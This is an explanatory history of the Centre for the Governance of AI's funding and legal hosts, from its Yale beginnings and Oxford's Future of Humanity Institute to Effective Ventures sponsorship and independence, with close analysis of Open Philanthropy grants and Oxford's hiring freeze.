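# How the Centre for the Governance of AI Was Funded, from Oxford Program to Independent Organization

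## The organization, its donors and the kinds of grant it received

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank with offices in Washington, DC and London. Its staff publish research on AI policy, advise governments and AI companies, and run fellowships for people entering the field. Researchers in AI governance study the laws, company practices and international agreements that could steer how people build and use AI, and the drawbacks of each. GovAI's current research topics include how a company should decide whether a model is safe to release, how AI affects jobs and wages, and how the United States and China compete over AI.

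Foundations and individual donors fund the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest donor on the public record. How a research group can use a donor's money depends a good deal on who is legally entitled to receive it, hire staff and sign contracts. For GovAI, that party changed three times between 2016 and 2024.

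### Names, hosts and founding dates

Allan Dafoe started the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale in 2016. The following year he joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford, and set up the Governance of AI Program there. The Centre for the Governance of AI replaced the program in 2018. In 2021 the centre left Oxford, partly to avoid the university's administrative rules, and continued as a project of Effective Ventures, a charity group that also included the Centre for Effective Altruism. The governance centre set up its own legal entities in 2024.

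| From | Name | Host | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Global Politics of AI Research Group | Yale University | Group inside a university |
| 2017 | Governance of AI Program | FHI, University of Oxford | Team inside a university institute |
| 2018 | Centre for the Governance of AI | FHI, University of Oxford | Research centre inside a university institute |
| 2021 | Centre for the Governance of AI | Effective Ventures | Project of a registered charity |
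| 2024 | Centre for the Governance of AI | None | US nonprofit with a UK subsidiary |

GovAI has at least three defensible founding dates. GovAI itself counts from its time at Yale, and its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it was founded ten years earlier. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, starts with the 2017 program. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives 2018, when GovAI took its present name. A tally of grants that starts in 2018 leaves out whatever the Yale group and the first Oxford program received.

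"Independence" has a similar problem, because it can refer to GovAI's separation from Oxford in 2021 or from its sponsor, Effective Ventures, in 2024. GovAI's staff use the word both ways, sometimes on the same page. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes GovAI as "now an entirely independent organization" after its exit from Effective Ventures, then thanks two departing board members for serving during the three years in which GovAI established itself independently of Oxford.

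The short history on GovAI's website blurs the two events further by saying that the group left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent 501(c)(3), a US tax status that exempts charities from federal income tax. That was the aim in 2021, but GovAI did not have a 501(c)(3) of its own until the 2024 separation. Until then, its sponsor held the tax status. Sources also differ on the month in 2021. The EA Forum contributors give June, while GovAI announced its relaunch as a nonprofit on 29 October, having already made its plans public.

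### FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk of extinction. It ran for nineteen years, though he had intended it to last three. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and at its peak it had around 40 staff. Dafoe's governance team grew into its largest group.

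Administratively, though, all of these people belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which the Future of Humanity Institute called its "organizational home" in its closing statement. Neither FHI nor the governance team within it could hire staff or handle a grant outside the faculty's procedures. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

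### The donors

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for many of them. Open Philanthropy therefore writes on its grant pages that it "recommended" a grant. For most of GovAI's history it makes sense to treat the pair as a single donor, since one group of people chose the grants and one couple funded most of them. This has become slightly less true as Open Philanthropy has worked more with other major donors, which is the reason it gave for renaming itself Coefficient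 Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly organizes rounds in which organizations apply, evaluators recommend grants, and wealthy donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, pay for them. A grant "from SFF" therefore comes from one of these donors.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that spends donations on behalf of university research groups. For example, it might pay a contractor an institute wants to use, without the money entering the university's accounts. Donors who want to help a university team while avoiding delays from the university's purchasing rules can give to BERI instead.

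GovAI has also had a changing group of smaller or less regular supporters. In its *Annual Report 2020*, from the Oxford years, the team thanked Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute (a US nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies) and the European Research Council. While under its sponsor, GovAI said that most of its money so far had come from Open Philanthropy, and listed the Waking Up Foundation, SFF, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and the Long-Term Future Fund as its other main institutional donors. It did not accept donations from for-profit organizations at the time. For 2024 it added Longview Philanthropy (which advises large donors), Frank Batten IV and several anonymous individuals. Because of the anonymous gifts, outsiders can calculate Open Philanthropy's share only of the money whose origin is public.

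The EA Forum contributors counted nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy up to July 2022, over $600,000 from SFF and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund. These totals seem to cover only money given to GovAI by name. They can't include the award of up to £13.3 million that FHI received in 2018, some of it meant for AI governance, because that award alone is several times larger. So a good part of what Open Philanthropy spent on this group of people may never appear under GovAI's name.

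### Who holds the money

A donor who supports a research group inside a university gives the money to the university, which decides whether to accept it. A department then makes it available to the group. Sandberg describes one small FHI grant that the funder and then the university approved, but that nobody could spend until the Faculty of Philosophy paid it into FHI's account. Universities also commonly keep part of a grant for overheads (shared costs such as buildings, payroll and legal advice), at a rate that varies with the university and the funder.

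The university is also the employer, and this probably matters more. Appointment panels for FHI posts included faculty members from outside the institute, and Sandberg writes that this pushed some hires towards people whose work conventional academics would recognize. He says senior posts for researchers from outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". Dismissing anybody was also close to impossible, in his account, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and a faculty administrator would no doubt stress that the rules protect against problems such as favoritism in appointments. Being part of the university also gave the group the Oxford name, doctoral students, and colleagues in other departments.

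A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that acts as the legal entity for a project that doesn't have its own. It receives the project's donations, keeps them in its own accounts for the project's use, employs the staff and signs the contracts, usually for a percentage of the money. This appeals to projects because they can begin work before setting up their own charity. Effective Ventures could sponsor projects in both the UK and the US. Its UK arm is a registered charity, as Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) sets out, and its US arm is a 501(c)(3) corporation.

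Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* lists a grant of about $116,000 from SFF's first round of 2023. It gives the source as Jaan Tallinn and the receiving charity as the Effective Ventures Foundation, with GovAI named only as the purpose of the grant. The entry comes from a secondary database, so it is not definitive.

A sponsored project gives up final authority. GovAI's director made its day-to-day decisions, and GovAI operated separately from the sponsor's other projects, but it was legally under the authority of the Effective Ventures trustees. GovAI had its own advisory board and promised to follow that board's recommendations, while acknowledging that they were "not yet binding". One of GovAI's donors, Effective Altruism Funds, belonged to the same charity group as its sponsor.

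In 2024 GovAI became a separate charity that takes its own donations, employs its own staff and answers to its own board. It consists of a US nonprofit that controls a UK company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that British nonprofits often use. Its advisory board became a formal board of directors. GovAI also had to pay for people to run its payroll and keep its accounts. It more than doubled its operations team that year, partly to take over work that Effective Ventures had been doing.

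### Three kinds of grant

General support is money that the recipient may spend on any part of its work. When Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended a grant to GovAI in November 2024, it used exactly this label. The donor is backing the organization and its director's judgment, and has no formal say over which topics the staff take up. (An informal say is another matter, since most general support runs out after a few years and the director will want it renewed.)

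Earmarked funding is for a named purpose, such as a post, a workshop or a research project. In its early years FHI had little unrestricted money, so its staff took on work they thought less relevant in order to "pay the bills", Sandberg writes. The European Union funded their first major project, which was on the ethics of human enhancement. They produced the outputs the grant required while keeping time for the questions they cared about more.

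Hiring-conditional funding is money that a donor promises but releases only as the recipient fills the posts it is meant to fund. The words "up to" in a funding announcement can indicate this kind of condition. The 2018 award to FHI was close to this form. *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (Oxford Martin School, 2018) describes £6 million up front, with further funds for recruiting staff.

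An invented example shows how much the form of a grant matters. Suppose a donor announces £600,000 over two years, and the director plans to employ four researchers at £75,000 a year each. Two researchers start on the first day, a third arrives after a year, and the director never finds a fourth. Salaries come to £300,000 for the first two researchers and £75,000 for the third, which leaves £225,000 of the announced sum.

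If the £600,000 was general support, the director can spend the remaining £225,000 on something else, such as fifteen short fellowships at £15,000 each. If the donor earmarked the grant for the four research posts, the director can't spend the £225,000 on anything else, and must ask the donor for more time or a new purpose, or return the money. If the grant was hiring-conditional, with the donor paying £75,000 a year for each filled post, the £225,000 never arrives, although the announcement and most lists of grants will still show £600,000.

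How quickly a hiring-conditional grant pays out also depends partly on the host. The director of a separate charity can respond to slow hiring by raising the salary, advertising in another country or changing the job. In a university, people other than the donor and the director control the salary scale and the appointment panel. Much of the 2018 award to FHI stayed unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited capacity for hiring and the freezes that followed.

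## The first grants and the 2018 Oxford award, 2016 to 2018

### Dafoe's research money at Yale and Oxford

Allan Dafoe ran the Global Politics of AI Research Group while he was an assistant professor of political science at Yale. The earliest grants for this work in Open Philanthropy's public records are from 2017, so it isn't clear whether the group had many costs in 2016 or who covered them.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, for research on the global politics of advanced AI. The money was for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences and other research costs. It also helped pay for the group's move away from Yale. Dafoe planned to do part of the work at FHI over the following year, and the gifts covered his salary, moving costs and health insurance in Oxford.

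After the move, Open Philanthropy recommended another £323,646 ($429,770) for the same research, this time to the University of Oxford. This brought its total recommended funding for Dafoe's research to $729,090 across two universities.

Open Philanthropy lists the Oxford gift under the university's name, so anyone adding up GovAI's early funding from the grants to FHI alone will miss it, even though Dafoe led the work from FHI. Good Ventures publishes its own entries for the same gifts, so combining the two websites' entries counts them twice.

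### General support for FHI in 2017

Open Philanthropy was also becoming a major donor to FHI, the institute Dafoe was joining. In March 2017 it recommended £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) in general support, a large sum for the institute. The Oxford Martin School, which paid for FHI's launch, had given it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, according to Sandberg.

FHI was spending about £1 million a year by then. Most of its income came from academic grants, which are large, irregular and hard to predict. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI planned to add £1 million of the grant to its unrestricted reserves, which stood at about £327,000, and to spend the rest on new junior staff.

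The reserves also helped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with hiring. With £327,000, it might have to tell a good candidate that the job depended on a grant application, but with £1.3 million it could make a firm offer. It could also keep paying researchers between project grants. FHI gave much the same reason in its announcement, saying it would depend less on large academic grants and could hire more flexibly.

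Nick Beckstead, the Open Philanthropy program officer who investigated the grant, based his case largely on FHI's director, Nick Bostrom. He considered Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) the best strategic analysis of risks from advanced AI so far, and thought the grant might help Bostrom produce more. He also valued the breadth of FHI's researchers, their sympathy with effective altruism and their technical work with Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record on strategic questions about AI risk. (Beckstead was no stranger to the institute: Sandberg names him and Bostrom as co-authors of one of the policy reports that FHI staff worked on.)

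Open Philanthropy was fairly frank about its reservations:

- FHI's junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior researcher of the kind who runs a university lab, and might choose or carry out projects less well as a result.
- Much of FHI's most important work seemed to come from Bostrom himself. His own work already had funding and he gave junior staff little guidance, so extra money might achieve much less than its size suggested.
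- The institute had little experience of policy analysis and advocacy.
- It also had limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology, which could hurt its credibility on both subjects.

Dafoe's program partly addressed the concerns about supervision and policy experience, since he was a political scientist who led a team of younger researchers on a shared subject. Open Philanthropy didn't mention such a program in its published reasons for the grant. But it was paying for Dafoe's move to Oxford that year, so its staff presumably had some idea of what he and FHI were planning.

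The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was already working on AI strategy, which its *Annual Review 2016* lists among its core research areas. FHI also named AI strategy as one of four themes that the 2017 grant would support. Open Philanthropy wrote in the notice of its July 2018 award, *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, that the general support had "helped fund part of the Governance of AI program", but gave no amount. The money probably came from the roughly £620,000 that FHI had set aside for junior staff, though general support also left FHI free to use its reserves.

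### The July 2018 award

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a series of awards to FHI worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. The awards covered risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and macrostrategy, which is FHI's term for working out what matters most for humanity's long-term future.

One of the largest parts of the award was for the Research Scholars Programme, in which early-career researchers spent two years at FHI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher, led this education and training program. The other large parts were for keeping and attracting staff in biosecurity research and in the Governance of AI Program. The Oxford Martin School said the donation would cover the Research Scholars Programme until 2021 and fully fund up to eight graduate students. It called the gift the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

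The award was also very large for FHI, which had been spending about £1 million a year in early 2017. Spread evenly over three years, the maximum comes to about £4.5 million a year. Sandberg's figures for what FHI received from the Oxford Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors up to 2016 add up to about £4.2 million, less than a third of the award's maximum.

FHI couldn't spend money at that rate without hiring many people, which is probably why Open Philanthropy committed part of the sum and made the rest "conditional on successful hiring". The condition also fits its earlier worry that extra money might not achieve much at FHI, although it published no reasoning for the 2018 award comparable to its 2017 list of strengths and reservations. The 2017 list ended with follow-up questions, such as whom FHI had hired, what they had produced and whether the reserves had been useful.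 Open Philanthropy didn't answer them in its notice of the 2018 award.

Sandberg describes FHI's money from Open Philanthropy as "generous and unrestricted". That description fits the 2017 grant better than the 2018 award, which had named programs and a hiring condition. FHI may still have had plenty of freedom within each program, since the published conditions do not cover the choice of research questions, for example.

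### Why the published figures differ

Figures for the 2018 award differ because some are maximums and others are commitments, and some are in pounds and others in dollars. Open Philanthropy also revised the amounts five times, in November 2018, June 2019, September 2019, December 2020 and January 2021. Good Ventures has a version of the notice that stops at the September 2019 revision, so readers can see what changed afterwards.

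| Figure | Published by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £13.3 million | Oxford Martin School, October 2018 | The maximum, rounded |
| £6 million | Oxford Martin School, October 2018 | The commitment at the start |
| £13,328,434 | Good Ventures, as of September 2019 | The maximum |
| $12,066,810 | Good Ventures, as of September 2019 | Money committed so far |
| £13,428,434 | Open Philanthropy, as of January 2021 | The maximum, now £100,000 higher |
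| $12,250,810 | Open Philanthropy, as of January 2021 | Money committed so far |

Oxford's £13.3 million is therefore the older maximum, rounded, and does not conflict with Open Philanthropy's £13.4 million. Oxford announced the award on 10 October 2018, before the first revision, so the original maximum must already have been close to £13.3 million.

The two figures in Open Philanthropy's notice are easier to misread because they are in different currencies. Open Philanthropy committed a good deal less than 91% of the maximum, which is the share a reader would get by dividing 12.25 by 13.43 without converting them.

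To compare the figures, one has to convert dollars into pounds. Open Philanthropy gave Dafoe's Oxford gift in both currencies, at a rate that works out to about $1.328 per pound. At that rate the commitment comes to:

$12,250,810 ÷ 1.328 ≈ £9.2 million

£9.2 million ÷ £13.4 million ≈ 69%

Open Philanthropy committed roughly 70% of the award's maximum value. This is an estimate, because it probably converted the money in stages and does not publish the rates. The pound was weaker at some points during the award. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*, a notice of further grants in May 2020, converts £1,298,023 to $1,586,224, or about $1.22 per pound. At that rate the commitment would be worth £10.0 million, or 75% of the maximum, and the true share is probably no higher.

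Most of the increase seems to have come early. The commitment started at £6 million, about 45% of the maximum, and had reached around £9.1 million, or 68%, by September 2019, converted at the same rate of $1.328 to the pound. The extra £3.1 million may well reflect posts that FHI had filled by then, though Open Philanthropy doesn't list them.

The commitment then rose by only $184,000 between September 2019 and January 2021, while the maximum rose by £100,000, or about $133,000. Most of the new commitment could therefore be the £100,000 that Open Philanthropy had just added. About £4.2 million of the maximum was uncommitted at both the start and the end of this period.

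The award's three years ended around the middle of 2021, and Open Philanthropy still listed the award at $12,250,810 in 2025. Going by the public record, between £3.4 million and £4.2 million of the announced donation never became a commitment. But Open Philanthropy also lists separate grants to FHI of $1,586,224 and $3,121,861 for research scholars and $939,263 for doctoral positions, and some of these may have paid for things the 2018 award would otherwise have covered.

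Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant stayed unspent. He could mean the roughly £4 million that Open Philanthropy never committed, committed money that FHI couldn't use, or some of each. No public accounts show which.

### The governance program's share and its other donors

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Oxford has published a breakdown of the 2018 award by program, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was for AI governance or how much the governance team spent. Open Philanthropy named governance among the largest pieces, so its share can't have been trivial, but the pieces might have differed greatly in size. It is also unclear which programs' posts made up the conditional part of the award.

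Open Philanthropy gave at least $729,090 for governance work, the amount it granted to Yale and Oxford specifically for Dafoe's research. If all the money it committed to FHI under the 2017 and 2018 grants had also gone to governance, the total would be about $15 million. The true figure is between these amounts and probably far from both, since the FHI grants paid for some governance work but also for biosecurity, training and much else.

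Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI totaling $20.4 million, and the 2018 award makes up 60% of that. None of the eight has the governance program in its title.

Some other donors gave to the program more directly. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI listed $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute next to the £13.3 million award to FHI. The grant entry, the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), has four strands of work:

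- AI research and policy thinking in China;
- changing relationships between governments and AI companies;
- ways to verify agreements on how countries develop and use AI;
- properties of AI systems that might affect how states approach governance.

The Future of Life Institute listed Dafoe at Yale, so it is unclear whether Yale or Oxford handled the money. GovAI wrote only that "we have received" it.

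This money may have come from Elon Musk. In its *2018 Annual Report* (2019), the Future of Life Institute thanked Musk for making possible $2 million in grants to ten projects on keeping artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial. Dafoe's project was probably one of the ten, given its subject and the year GovAI reported the grant.

GovAI also reported working with Baobao Zhang, a doctoral student at Yale and a GovAI research affiliate, on a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Part of this money went to a survey of American public opinion. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported their answers. It named two funders, the Fund and Good Ventures.

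The dates suggest that Good Ventures' contribution to the fieldwork came from a grant made before the large Oxford award, which Open Philanthropy dates to July 2018. The gifts to Yale are a plausible source, since they covered research expenses and Zhang was at Yale, but Zhang and Dafoe don't say which grant they used. The $250,000 was for more than one survey. The Future of Humanity Institute said the Fund's support would allow regular reports on public opinion in the United States, China and the European Union.

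In 2018, GovAI also thanked the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that funds academic research, without stating an amount. In the following year's report, it thanked the Future of Life Institute, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, and "especially" Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy gave $729,090, or 58%, of the roughly $1.26 million in funding for governance work with published amounts. The Future of Life Institute and the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund gave the rest. These figures leave out whatever the team received through FHI in 2017 and 2018, so they may make its funding look more mixed than it was. If governance had received 15% of the money committed in the large award, purely as an illustration, this would have added about $1.8 million and raised Open Philanthropy's share to 83%.

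### Who joined the governance team, 2018 to 2020

The program started small. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of nine people at the 2017 launch: Dafoe, Bostrom, Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung, Carrick Flynn, Baobao Zhang, Roxanne Heston, Tanya Singh and Laura Pomarius. Not all of them held governance posts; Bostrom, for instance, ran the whole Future of Humanity Institute. In an update soon afterwards, the institute described Dafoe as the program's co-director and advertised an internship in AI policy and governance.

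GovAI published its staff numbers every year from 2018, with the names of most new arrivals.

| End of | Core researchers | Affiliates and collaborators | New arrivals named by GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | No number given | Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung (project managers) |
| 2019 | 7 | 16 | Toby Shevlane (researcher); Ben Garfinkel and Remco Zwetsloot (doctoral scholars); Hiski Haukkala (policy expert) |
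| 2020 | 9 | 21 | Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart (visiting senior research fellows); Eoghan Stafford (visiting researcher); Alexis Carlier (project manager) |

The first new posts after the award were management roles for Leung and Anderljung, together equivalent to one and a half full-time posts. Dafoe hoped they would let the team grow. Leung was also finishing a doctorate at Oxford on who would govern AI. Anderljung gave his title as Head of Operations and Policy Engagement when he shared the annual report on the EA Forum. By then Dafoe was an associate professor and senior research fellow at Oxford and had published the program's first research agenda.

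The core team grew by only four researchers, from five in 2018 to nine in 2020, and even this may overstate the growth in permanent capacity. GovAI described the five researchers in 2018 as full-time but did not use the word in its counts for 2019 and 2020. It is also unclear whether the nine included the three visitors who arrived in 2020. If they did, the number of researchers on ordinary contracts may have fallen.

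Among the people who arrived in 2019 and 2020, GovAI introduced only Shevlane simply as a researcher. The other new researchers came mostly as students or visitors. Garfinkel wasn't new, since he had been there at the launch. He and Zwetsloot may have held two of the graduate scholarships that the 2018 award paid for, but GovAI didn't match people to grants. Trager was an academic at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Barnhart at the University of California, San Diego. GovAI's publication list for 2020 still gave those affiliations.

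Visiting posts and scholarships suit a team in this position because a professor can help for a year or two without giving up a permanent job, and a doctoral student gets a degree as well as an income. Both may also have been easier to arrange than ordinary university jobs. But the people who hold them have other commitments, and many of them leave.

Several early members had moved on by the end of 2020. Flynn, Heston and Zwetsloot worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, DC, and Zhang was at Cornell University. Leung had left her management post, and Carlier took over as project manager. GovAI's report for that year still listed Flynn, Zwetsloot, Zhang and Leung as affiliates, so its growing network included people who had once been closer to the core team. Several affiliates wrote papers with Dafoe's staff, but the size of the network is a poor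 measure of how many people the grants employed.

GovAI also started a fellowship for people entering the field. More than 250 people applied for the first round in summer 2019, and GovAI accepted five, or about 2%. Seven fellows joined in 2020, when it accepted around 5% of applicants.

These numbers make a general shortage of interested people an unlikely explanation for the core team's slow growth. They don't rule out a shortage of experienced researchers, because a good summer fellow might not be ready for a senior post. But GovAI's report for 2018 had already described a problem with hiring itself. GovAI was getting many applications from researchers around the world, and was working with FHI's operations staff to expand its "hiring pipeline capacity".

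## Limits inside Oxford and the decision to leave, 2019 to 2021

By 2019 FHI had more money than it could easily use to hire staff. It would receive part of the 2018 award only as it filled new posts, and it couldn't fill a post without the Faculty of Philosophy. GovAI was a team within FHI, so it depended on the same faculty. GovAI left Oxford in 2021, after the university ruled that Allan Dafoe couldn't combine his Oxford post with a job at the AI company DeepMind. By then some of its donors had begun to pay for its work through a charity outside Oxford.

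### Why FHI had trouble spending its money

FHI couldn't use its money to outbid other employers because new staff had to fit Oxford's pay structure. The journalist Tom Ough describes this limit in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), for which he interviewed many former staff. By his account, even an extra million pounds from a donor would not have changed what FHI could pay its young administrators. He reports that some of them could have earned vast salaries in business but came because they believed in the work.

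FHI's short contracts were another obstacle. In an online discussion of Sandberg's report, the philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out that they put off mid-career academics. Someone with a family is unlikely to leave a tenured job for a two-year post. This was awkward because Open Philanthropy had worried in 2017 that FHI's junior researchers lacked senior supervision.

Even small grants could take a lot of work. FHI's administrators joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Carrick Flynn, who was at the governance program's launch, wrote in the same discussion that the number was real, because he had needed 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account. At five minutes per email, that is about 26 hours of work on a grant the university had already accepted.

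Some money that donors offered never reached FHI. Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, led a project to forecast the first wave of Covid-19. He wanted to expand it to cover the whole world and warn of a second wave, but the expansion didn't happen. Ough writes that a philanthropic donor offered to pay for it, but that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers.

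Bostrom told Ough that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them forty years later, whereas FHI wanted to change its staff as its research changed. He was exaggerating, but FHI did fit poorly in the faculty. It had outgrown the faculty, according to Ough, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers. An office that handled a few philosophy appointments a year would have struggled with FHI's plans even if everyone had been on good terms.

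### The freeze on hiring and fundraising

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote in its closing statement that the faculty imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. Sandberg says the same in almost the same words, and adds that the freeze eventually led FHI to lose its lead researchers and many of its junior ones. Both documents come from FHI's own staff, so they don't independently confirm each other.

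Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. Every former staff member he spoke to believed that Oxford intended the restrictions to stifle FHI's work. The pandemic may explain part of the slowdown, since Oxford seems to have paused hiring across the whole university when it began. But a temporary pause doesn't explain the ban on fundraising, which Chappell described as extremely unusual, or why FHI still had trouble hiring after its staff returned to the office.

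The freeze had some gaps. Ough writes that FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions to the hiring ban. Open Philanthropy also raised the maximum of the 2018 award by £100,000, in a revision dated either December 2020 or January 2021. Either the fundraising ban didn't cover additions to existing awards, or Open Philanthropy had agreed to the increase earlier and published it late.

The hiring freeze also held back the part of the 2018 award that was conditional on new posts, but it can't explain all of the unspent money. According to figures from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, new commitments nearly stopped after September 2019, about a year before the freeze if Ough's date is right. Sandberg's other explanation, that the faculty had limited capacity for hiring, fits that first year better.

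### What can be said for the faculty

Oxford has said very little about this in public. When FHI closed in 2024, a spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on the closure after doing so. The university also called the decision "difficult" and thanked the research team in a statement to the student newspaper, quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. Neither statement mentions the freeze.

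Ough sent the university detailed questions, and it replied with the statement about structures. Several FHI staff said relations with the faculty got worse under Chris Timpson, who became its chair in 2018. Ough asked Timpson for an interview, but he declined. So nobody from the faculty has given its reasons on the record, and most of the arguments in the faculty's favor come from people who worked at FHI.

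Some of the complaints they describe were minor. The university criticized FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for traveling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly charges. But a university is responsible for its employees' safety and data, so its administrators would have had reason to worry about a large group that ignored the rules.

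Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who spent four years dealing with the faculty as an FHI administrator, is more critical of his former employer. He wrote that the breakdown "really was not one-sided", and he expected that Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was the biggest single cause of the outcome. He also thought FHI should have fixed its administrative problems early on instead of praising staff for working extreme hours. But his experience was mostly of FHI's earlier years, and he left well before the freeze.

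Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly to blame. He writes that its staff didn't put enough effort into university politics, that they misjudged several times how other parts of the university would take their messages, and that FHI kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. But Flynn writes that "FHI died because Oxford killed it".

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, suggested a more basic difference. The faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, he told Ough, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. Outside funding made this difference easier for FHI to ignore, because its researchers no longer needed conventional publications to pay for their posts, but they still needed the faculty's approval for almost everything else.

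FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its main donor, to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, to give FHI more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this was badly received. Open Philanthropy had given the faculty the largest donation in its history, but even that apparently didn't get FHI much freedom.

### Grants that went around the university

Donors could also bypass the university by giving to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Open Philanthropy had earlier funded BERI to help the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support. It thought BERI might come to help researchers at other universities in the same way.

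Oxford's rules were therefore not unique, although relations between FHI and its faculty may have been unusually poor. As late as 2023, Open Philanthropy described BERI's services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels", according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*.

These grants took both routes:

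| Date | Amount | Purpose | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | $939,263 | Doctoral positions | FHI |
| May 2020 | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme | FHI |
| May 2020 | $450,000 | General support for GovAI | BERI |
| First half of 2021 | $17,000 | General support for GovAI | BERI |
| November 2021 | $400,000 | FHI's administration and operations | Effective Ventures Foundation UK |

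In the first half of 2020, Open Philanthropy still sent much more money directly to FHI than to BERI for GovAI. The table doesn't list every grant to FHI, so it can't show what share of the money bypassed Oxford. If the freeze began in late 2020, it can't have been the reason for the May 2020 grant to GovAI. The ordinary difficulty of hiring and paying people through the university is a more likely reason.

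Open Philanthropy wrote that GovAI planned to use the $450,000 for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. The grant was for general support, so GovAI could change this plan. The visitors were probably Robert Trager, Joslyn Barnhart and Eoghan Stafford, the three who arrived in 2020. If GovAI counted them among its nine core researchers that year, a third of the core team may have depended on money from outside the university.

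Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support reviewed GovAI's proposal, and its members' "aggregated judgments" determined the size of the grant. The grant notice doesn't explain how Open Philanthropy combined those judgments.

The $450,000 grant works out at $150,000 per visitor, but the three visits may have cost a different amount, because the committee may have given more or less than GovAI asked for. Open Philanthropy used the same committee and gave the same explanation for its grants to FHI that year, in *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* and in its notice of the money for research scholars. In all three cases it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups. The most detailed of those, the 2017 case for FHI, was largely about Bostrom and didn't mention the governance program. Open Philanthropy therefore published no assessment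 of GovAI's own strengths and weaknesses when it made its first sizable grant to GovAI by name.

The 2021 grant through BERI was far smaller. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* lists it as $17,000 from Jed McCaleb, made in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round that year. The database marks the entry as needing attention, so the amount may be unreliable. A grant of $17,000 would have paid for only a few months of a research assistant's time, but it matters because a second donor had started to use the same route.

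The last grant in the table was for the rest of FHI, after GovAI had left. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational costs. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* dates the grant to November 2021, about a year into the fundraising freeze. Although FHI belonged to Oxford, the money went to the UK arm of Effective Ventures, an outside charity group that by then also sponsored GovAI.

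An outside charity can pay for a contractor, a visitor or an event, but it can't create a permanent Oxford post, enroll a doctoral student or renew a university contract. So FHI and GovAI still needed the faculty to employ anyone at Oxford.

### Dafoe's job and the end of the Oxford centre

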